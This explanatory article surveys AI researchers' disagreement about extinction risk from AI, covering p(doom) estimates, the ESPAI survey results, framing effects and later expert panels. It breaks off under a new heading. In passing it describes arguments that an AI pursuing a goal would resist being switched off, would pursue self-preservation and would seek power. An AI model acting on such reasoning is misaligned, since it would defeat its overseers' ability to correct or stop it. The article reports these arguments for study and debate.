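# AI researchers' disagreement about long-run risk: expertise, overconfidence and bias

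## What is the dispute about AI researchers' judgement?

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Some think this is likely if advanced AI is built. Others, with comparable training, think the chance is too small to worry about. They also disagree about whose opinion should count, and each camp suspects the other of not understanding the subject or of believing what is convenient.

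AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for more than a decade. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Many researchers fall between the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which between 38% and 51% of respondents,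 depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

### What the numbers mean

Long-run risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. People in the field call a person's estimate of this chance their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term has no fixed meaning or time limit. Some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists death by AI within 5 to 10 years and within 80 to 200 years among the possible meanings, and advises people to drop the term and say exactly what they are estimating.

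Yampolskiy's reported figure varies. Besides the 99%, Business Insider reports 99.9% "within the next hundred years", from a podcast interview, and Axios has 99.99%. In September 2026 a podcast host asked Yampolskiy whether the number had changed. Yampolskiy answered that the nines do not measure anything, according to the transcript from The Great Simplification (2026). They express a "general statement" that nobody can control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Yampolskiy compared the question to asking for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would put at zero.

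Yampolskiy's 99% is the chance of disaster if somebody builds superintelligence. The overall risk from superintelligence is that figure multiplied by the chance that somebody builds it. Someone who accepted the 99% but saw only a 2% chance of superintelligence this century would report a p(doom) for the century of about 2%. Yampolskiy's own overall estimate is close to 99%, because he expects AI systems to start improving themselves around 2027.

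The disagreement with LeCun remains even after the conditions are separated, because he denies the danger as well as guessing about dates. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft (Park, 2026, in a Korean report headed *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*).

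Neither LeCun nor Hinton claims to have measured the risk. Axios reports that LeCun calls any guess a wild one, and Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, calls such numbers a "gut feeling". Outsiders have to rely on these researchers' judgement, so its quality matters a great deal.

The median of a set of answers is the middle one, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 99%, the median is 5% and the mean is 23%. One extreme answer can therefore make the same group look calm or alarmed, depending on which figure is reported. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance, about one in ten occurs. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way, because extinction would happen at most once and leave nobody to compare it with the forecasts.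 Any evidence about calibration has to come from other forecasts by the same people.

Error, disagreement and bias are also separate, though people in this dispute often confuse them. An estimate is in error when it is far from what the evidence supports. Two people disagree when their estimates differ, which may happen because they have seen different evidence. Bias is a consistent push in one direction from something irrelevant to the truth, such as a salary or the wish to agree with friends. People can be right by luck despite being biased, or badly wrong without being biased. Yampolskiy and LeCun cannot both be close to the truth, but that does not mean either of them is biased.

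### The quarrel over whose opinion counts

Worry about machines that outthink people is nearly as old as computing. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, all founders of the field or close to it, raised the problem. The present argument took shape in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that the danger should be taken seriously, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned of it publicly.

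Many computer scientists replied that the people warning about AI did not understand the technology. Lanier argued in *The Myth Of AI* (November 2014) that talk of machines taking over adds "a layer of religious thinking" to what should be a technical field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in an interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) that Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees "don't work in AI themselves", and that people who do work in AI know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. Ford likewise wrote in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) that none of the prominent public figures giving warnings were AI experts.

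The worried side answered that the critics had not read the relevant work and that plenty of AI researchers were worried too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects smarter-than-human AI to end in catastrophe, replied to Lanier's commentators within days. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) said that some of them had fallen for common misconceptions and probably hadn't had time to read Bostrom's book. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed worried researchers, all of them senior academics or well-respected industry scientists with strong statements on record.

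In 2016 both sides tried to settle the dispute by counting researchers' opinions. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed leading AI researchers and wrote that few of "the people who should really know" saw AI as a threat to humanity. The survey had 80 responses, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Asked when superintelligence would arrive, nobody said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

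Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had asked respondents for a date, not whether they saw a threat, and then treated everyone who answered "more than 25 years" as unconcerned. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known researchers to take the risk seriously, had given that answer. They added that Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers about outcomes, and that more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

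Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, since a question about timing cannot show whether people expect harm. Their own figure also needs careful interpretation, because "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) reports early survey results in which AI scientists gave "existential catastrophe" an average probability of 8%. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that data should decide the question.

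Russell's criticism of his colleagues grew harsher over the next few years. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he wrote that AI researchers had put their effort into "various forms of denial" instead of serious debate. Perhaps the most common reply was that people can always switch the machine off. Russell answered that a machine pursuing any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it will fail at the goal if it is off. Andrew Ng had compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes, as well as on how far away the problem is. He also thought it absurd to attribute the concern to ignorance, since Turing and Minsky had shared it.

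A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, said without giving an argument that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against attack. He was guessing about motives, based mostly on the lack of an argument, and critics make the same sort of guess about people who worry about long-run risk.

In May 2023, many of the best-known scientists in the field, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This made it very hard to maintain that only outsiders worry. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the statement as widely endorsed by senior researchers, which is fair. But the statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about,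 so someone with a p(doom) of 2% could sign it as readily as someone at 90%.

With eminent insiders on both sides, the argument shifted toward motives. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that people outside the field show more common sense than experts, who tend to ask for more grant money and more time. He added that some people "get paid really well" to keep working on control.

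### Three kinds of expertise

Much of this dispute depends on what "expert" means. The word covers at least three different skills: building AI systems, knowing the arguments and experiments that bear on long-run risk, and estimating the probabilities of future events with reasonable accuracy. LeCun's Turing Award is much stronger evidence of the first skill than of the other two.

People with great technical ability do not necessarily know the arguments about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, one of the world's leading mathematicians, describes the debate in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) as a series of layers, starting with the objections that occur to everyone at first, followed by the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. He writes that until recently his own objections came from the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation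 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in which his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. Russell had published an answer to that sort of argument years earlier. The recording never appeared, and Gowers suspects that this was partly because he had said little that would interest Yudkowsky.

Field's survey measured the two bodies of knowledge separately, since a person can score high on one and low on the other. He asked AI experts how well they knew machine-learning ideas such as logistic regression, and how well they knew ideas from the safety literature such as instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would share sub-goals such as self-preservation.

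Still, someone can know a rejoinder without finding it convincing. LeCun has long argued in public that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, so unfamiliarity with the topic is a poor explanation of his view. Brooks also made a reasonable point that people who know the risk literature thoroughly may know little about how hard it is to make a real system work, even if he used it to dismiss people rather than answer them.

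AI researchers get much less feedback on long-run forecasts than on their technical work. They find out within days or weeks whether an idea for a system works, and adjust, but they get no such correction when they predict the state of the world in 2060. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. Dafoe and Russell cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. One anecdote is weak evidence, and experts have also erred in the opposite direction. Lanier points to the "AI winters", the slumps in funding that followed when researchers promised too much too soon.

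A person may have the expertise to make some claims but not others. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI might soon kill everyone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that Coxon, who had worked at the two companies for about three years, could speak to what people there think, but that other claims were outside his expertise. It would be useful to sort LeCun's and Yampolskiy's claims in the same way.

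### Two explanations and how to test them

If researchers' estimates of long-run risk reflect what they know, those who know more should agree more closely, because they are responding to the same facts and arguments. Their past predictions about AI should also have been more accurate than those of less informed people.

The estimates might instead reflect each researcher's background and social surroundings. If so, they should vary with factors that carry little information about the risk, such as subfield, employer, education and friends. They should also shift with the wording of the question even when its substance stays the same, which psychologists call a framing effect.

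Neither set of predictions is clear-cut. People who read the same blogs and go to the same parties will come to agree whether or not they are right. King complains that some have started to use a high p(doom) as a badge of membership, and agreement of that kind is not evidence about the danger. A forecasting record therefore matters as well as agreement. Differences between subfields are ambiguous too, since a specialist may have seen something that others haven't. If safety researchers worry more than other AI researchers, the job may have made them worry, or they may have taken it because they were already worried, which would be a selection effect.

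Both explanations can be partly true, even of one person. An engineer who fixes the stupid mistakes of current systems every day has learned something real about them, but may be wrong to assume that their successors will fail in the same ways. A safety researcher who looks every day for ways that AI could go wrong may be misled in the opposite direction. Money and pride could also bias either of them, so any test for bias has to apply to both. LeCun has founded an AI company, and Yampolskiy has built a career on the claim that nobody can control superintelligence.

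Wording is the easiest of these influences to isolate because a survey team can randomly assign researchers to different versions of a question, as Grace and colleagues did, but not to different employers or subfields. Random assignment gives each version a similar mix of experts, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, differences in expertise cannot be the reason.

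## What probabilities do AI researchers give?

Most of the figures people quote for AI researchers' views of long-run risk come from one series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results are overdue. Katja Grace, who leads the series, described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. In March 2026 they had still not appeared, so the creator of a prediction market on the results, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), postponed its deadline. The newest published answers therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

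### Who answered

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It contacted around 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. The 2022 survey went only to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 took part. The 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers at the time, but O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) have since surveyed more than 4,000 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*

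An "AI researcher" in ESPAI is thus anybody with a recent paper at one of these venues. A graduate student with one paper counts as much as a Turing Award winner. The sample leaves out some of the people closest to the technology, because it excludes those who build the most advanced systems at companies but don't publish.

AI Impacts described the survey's topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to reply. It also paid respondents, and it tested the questions beforehand by asking people to explain what they thought each one meant.

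To fit more questions into a short survey, AI Impacts showed most of them to a random subset of respondents, between 5% and 50% of the total. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years because the rest received a different version, but some readers mistakenly concluded that the rest had skipped it. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Because the subsets were random, each should resemble the full set of respondents.

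### The 2023 answers

Nearly every respondent answered one general question about the long run. They were asked to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). They then divided 100 percentage points among five possible effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The examples given were rapid growth in human flourishing for "extremely good" and human extinction for "extremely bad".

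Near the end, each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", or else a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version asked about the same outcome when it results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the basic version and added a time limit of 100 years. Grace and colleagues report these results:

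| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the basic version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The headline "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is less precise than these questions. The first asks about any extremely bad outcome and assumes that HLMI arrives, so even respondents who think it never will must say how it would turn out. The other three combine extinction with disempowerment. Grace concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability respondents put on everyone dying, and there is some evidence that it was only a small part. Some respondents wrote in other catastrophes, and in her experience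 AI researchers often say they are more concerned about something other than extinction.

The second extinction question in the table received a higher median than the basic one. It should have received a lower one, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers, but the difference suggests that a question's wording can change these numbers.

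Even so, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Almost two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Most respondents thought that AI would probably go well but could go terribly, a view poorly represented by the public dispute between people like Yampolskiy and people like LeCun.

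The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in the two later surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the year by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers had come to expect very capable AI much sooner, but not to expect it to be more dangerous. The 2023 survey also invited authors from four new venues, but this is unlikely to explain the change, since their opinions were much the same as those of authors from the original two.

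The steady median is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems. People asked for a small probability tend to give a round number, and if many give 5%, the median can stay at exactly 5% even when many answers above and below it change.

### How a median of 5% goes with a mean of 16%

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 answers to the basic extinction question. The mean is higher because an answer can be at most five points below the median but up to 95 points above it. A single answer of 90% adds as much to the total as eighteen answers of 5%.

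The published figures show roughly which answers produced the mean of 16.2%. Of the people who answered this question, 47% gave at least 10%. The other 53% gave less than 10%, and nearly all of them gave 5% or less, because half of the whole group did. Even if they all answered as high as those limits allow, they contributed less than 3 of the 16.2 points in the mean. The remaining 13 to 16 points came from the 47%, whose answers must have averaged between 28% and 35%, about six times the median. The high mean therefore reflects high estimates from close to half the group, rather than a few extreme answers.

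The median is more useful for describing the typical researcher. The mean is the right summary for an outsider who doesn't know which respondents to believe and trusts them all equally, because picking one at random and adopting that person's estimate gives, on average, the mean. But the mean also gives full weight to careless answers, and a careless 90% distorts it far more than a careless 0%.

Reports often give only the mean or only the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, cites the mean of 14.4% for extinction risk within 100 years, from the third extinction question, for which the median was 5%. It sets this beside a list of estimates from well-known people, including more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks and 46% from Paul Christiano, both safety researchers, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, and less than 0.01% from LeCun. Such a list is good evidence of how widely prominent people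 disagree, but it can't show how common each view is, because it includes only famous people who have stated a number in public.

### Earlier surveys

Several other surveys of AI experts came before ESPAI reached its present size. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put the five-outcome question to NeurIPS and ICML authors. The 524 respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome, lower than in any ESPAI survey. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 language-processing researchers, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

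The last of these figures is easy to misuse, because agreeing that something is plausible is different from giving it a 36% chance, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Grace and colleagues, who summarise the 2019 and 2022 surveys, also mention a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. This is close to ESPAI's result, in which a majority were also optimistic, but the poll did not ask for the chance of disaster.

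### Opinion in 2026

More recent surveys have gone to other groups and asked other questions, so none of them can serve as an update to the 5%.

The largest continuing effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up. Every month it collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It groups them together as "experts", so an economist's answer counts towards the "expert" result as much as an AI researcher's does. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Because LEAP follows the same people over time, the institute can check whether the average moved because individuals changed their minds or because different people replied.

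In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The average level that experts expected had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06 since the summer of 2025. Of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% had moved by one level or less.

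The scale measures the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good or bad, so none of these results is an estimate of long-run risk. Level 10 could describe a world in which AI cured most diseases or one in which it killed everybody. When the institute asked separately about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public.

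The panel also gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the date.

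The 2050 date applies only within the 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%, rather than 50%. This figure is approximate because medians from a group don't multiply exactly. The forecast is also about when a majority of panelists will agree that AGI has arrived, and they might be slow to do so.

One of the panel's short-range forecasts can already be partly checked. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would need. The best model scored 1.5 hours when the survey wave opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the wave closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress expected over eight months had come in under three weeks, though a single benchmark can't show whether the experts generally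 underestimate the pace of progress.

People who work on catastrophic risk full time give much higher probabilities. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. They also expected AGI soon, with a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance, even though the organisers' definition required AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones.

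The median of 25% is five times ESPAI's, on a similar question with a shorter time limit than the 100-year version. The summit's organisers invite people who work on these risks, which is a strong selection effect, so the difference does not show that opinion has risen fivefold since 2023. As several people pointed out when the results appeared, these 59 people also don't represent everyone in AI safety, because the guest list leaned towards one cluster of like-minded organisations.

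Selection of this kind can produce very large differences even without expertise. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, audience members answered a slightly altered version of ESPAI's basic extinction question, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this figure and ESPAI's partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

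The "350 experts" in a prominent 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, are not AI researchers either, but foreign policy specialists. They gave their views on who will control advanced AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expect domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI, and that more than 70% think a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change. These are opinions about politics, which foreign policy specialists may well know more about than computer scientists do, and they include no probability of extinction.

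Staff at the leading AI companies have been unusually outspoken in 2026, but only in individual statements. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said he personally put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has put it at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) compares these three estimates and notes that they rest on different assumptions. Irving's 50% could be spread over centuries. Williams could think a slowdown is likely and so have an overall estimate well below 70%.

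In July 2026, a larger group, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable systems), signed a milder statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so some of these companies' leaders share the concern. But only people who agree with a petition sign it, so the number of signatures can't show what share of the companies' researchers are worried.

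### Where researchers agree

ESPAI is still the best place to look for agreement, because its sample includes people with no particular interest in long-run risk. Its 2023 respondents agreed much more about ordinary harms than about extinction. They were asked about 11 scenarios for the next thirty years, and 86% said that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. For two other scenarios, 73% said the same: authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

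Respondents were also open to several ideas behind the case for worry. The median respondent gave about even odds that an argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly right. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, it could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority, 54%, called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

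This openness had limits. Respondents considered 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and they thought the least likely was taking actions to gain power, which is central to one prominent argument that AI could cause extinction. And 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can consistently hold that view and give extinction a 5% chance, because the question was about other people's reasons for worrying.

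Researchers disagreed about the best pace of AI progress. When AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose something slower than the current pace, 27% chose the current pace, and 39% chose something faster.

Respondents agreed most clearly on safety research, which AI Impacts defined as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's potential risks rather than making AI more capable. In 2023, 70% said society should give it more priority than it does, up from 49% in 2016. People who disagree widely about extinction can all want this, particularly because the definition covers every kind of risk from AI, including misinformation, which worried respondents most.

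## How much do the answers depend on the wording and on who replies?

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. Eight months earlier, the median ESPAI respondent had given a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. The UCL team presents its result as a "corrective" to the attention that long-term risks receive.

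The two figures measure different things. The 3% is a share of respondents, and the 5% is the probability of extinction that a typical respondent gave. A researcher may think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and be almost certain that it will flood the next election with fake videos. If asked for only one worry, that researcher may well choose the videos, which are likelier and closer. If every researcher answered this way, the UCL team would have found 0% worrying most about existential risk, and AI Impacts would still have found a median of 5%.

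ESPAI's own respondents combined these views. Grace and colleagues report that, among 11 scenarios, false information ranked first and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. The surveys also raised the subject differently. AI Impacts asked about extinction explicitly, while the UCL team gave respondents a blank text box, and people may not think of an opinion they hold when answering without a prompt.

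### What the 3% leaves out

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Of the 4,260 researchers in its final sample, 3,718 wrote something in the box. The team gave each answer up to three codes from a list of 51. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this work by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

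The team coded 3.4% of the answers as "existential risk" and had separate codes for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Because an answer could have more than one code, the share of people who named at least one of the four lies between 4% (the largest single share) and 10.4% (the sum of all four).

Some respondents were not thinking of long-run risk. One answer under "disempowerment" predicts the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which is close to ESPAI's wording, but an answer under "advanced AI" reads "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which does not express a fear of extinction. Still, Karanam concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

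No single worry was very common. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Environmental harm was at 1.3%, but this does not prove that researchers think AI is harmless to the environment.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their data support this only weakly, since 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had fairly modest systems in mind. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%).

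### Years, probabilities, tasks and jobs

The best evidence that wording matters comes from ESPAI's questions about timing, because AI Impacts assigned the different versions at random. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both. Yet the first group collectively put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

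Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same effect in the raw answers, so the calculation didn't cause it. Asked when the chance would reach 50%, researchers gave a median answer of 20 years. Asked for the chance within 20 years, they gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only when the period was 40 years.

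Grace and colleagues don't know which format produces better forecasts, so they weight both equally. The 17-year difference between the formats is larger than the 13-year change in their combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. That change probably reflects a real shift in opinion, though, because even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. A date from this survey is much less reliable than a comparison between two years in which researchers answered the same questions.

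AI Impacts found an even larger difference when it asked about jobs instead of tasks. It defines "full automation of labor" the same way as HLMI, except that machines must outdo human workers at every occupation instead of every task. A job is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. The difference was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

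Wording may not be the only cause of this difference. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that machines would take over last. Working through hard cases may have made full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents pictured physical work only when they thought about jobs, or forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed to ignore adoption.

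AI Impacts got a third estimate by asking researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. Depending on the question, the same group of researchers can appear to expect human-level AI within two decades or in about a century.

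Adamczewski found that answers about full automation are also sharply split, which the average doesn't show. For the years 2080 and 2100, they form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. He recommends combining the task and job questions. By his method, the median expert sees a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all of this work by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the later date for full automation, so most readers have seen only the date that makes researchers' timelines look shorter.

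Changes in wording don't always matter. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about the priority of safety research, and for half of them it added an example about reducing bias in AI models to the definition. The two halves gave practically the same answers.

### Percentages and odds

We can't infer from the timing results how much wording affects estimates of long-run risk. ESPAI's extinction questions differed somewhat in content and had medians of 5% or 10%, which is reassuring, but they all asked for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute changed that format in a 2023 study, and the answers changed enormously.

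The institute asked members of the public with college degrees to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, points out is lower by a factor of 750,000.

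The test changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which change affected the answers. Readers of the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, disagreed about this. One thought that a list of very rare events would lower people's answers more than the switch to odds would. Another expected the effect to persist with hardly any examples, since people mostly encounter odds in contexts like lotteries. The discussion also raised the question of whether AI experts would react the same way.

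Katja Grace doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a much smaller number. In AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, she argues that a researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were confused attempts to express tiny numbers. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that the low answers aren't necessarily better.

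This is a good argument against the idea that the typical AI researcher really means one in a million, but it works less well against a smaller distortion. Joshua Blake, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), guessed that many people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", which would make the median an upper limit on what they believe. They might settle on 1% or 0.5% after seeing a few examples of rare events. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of its next respondents the odds version.

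### A vote share reported as a probability

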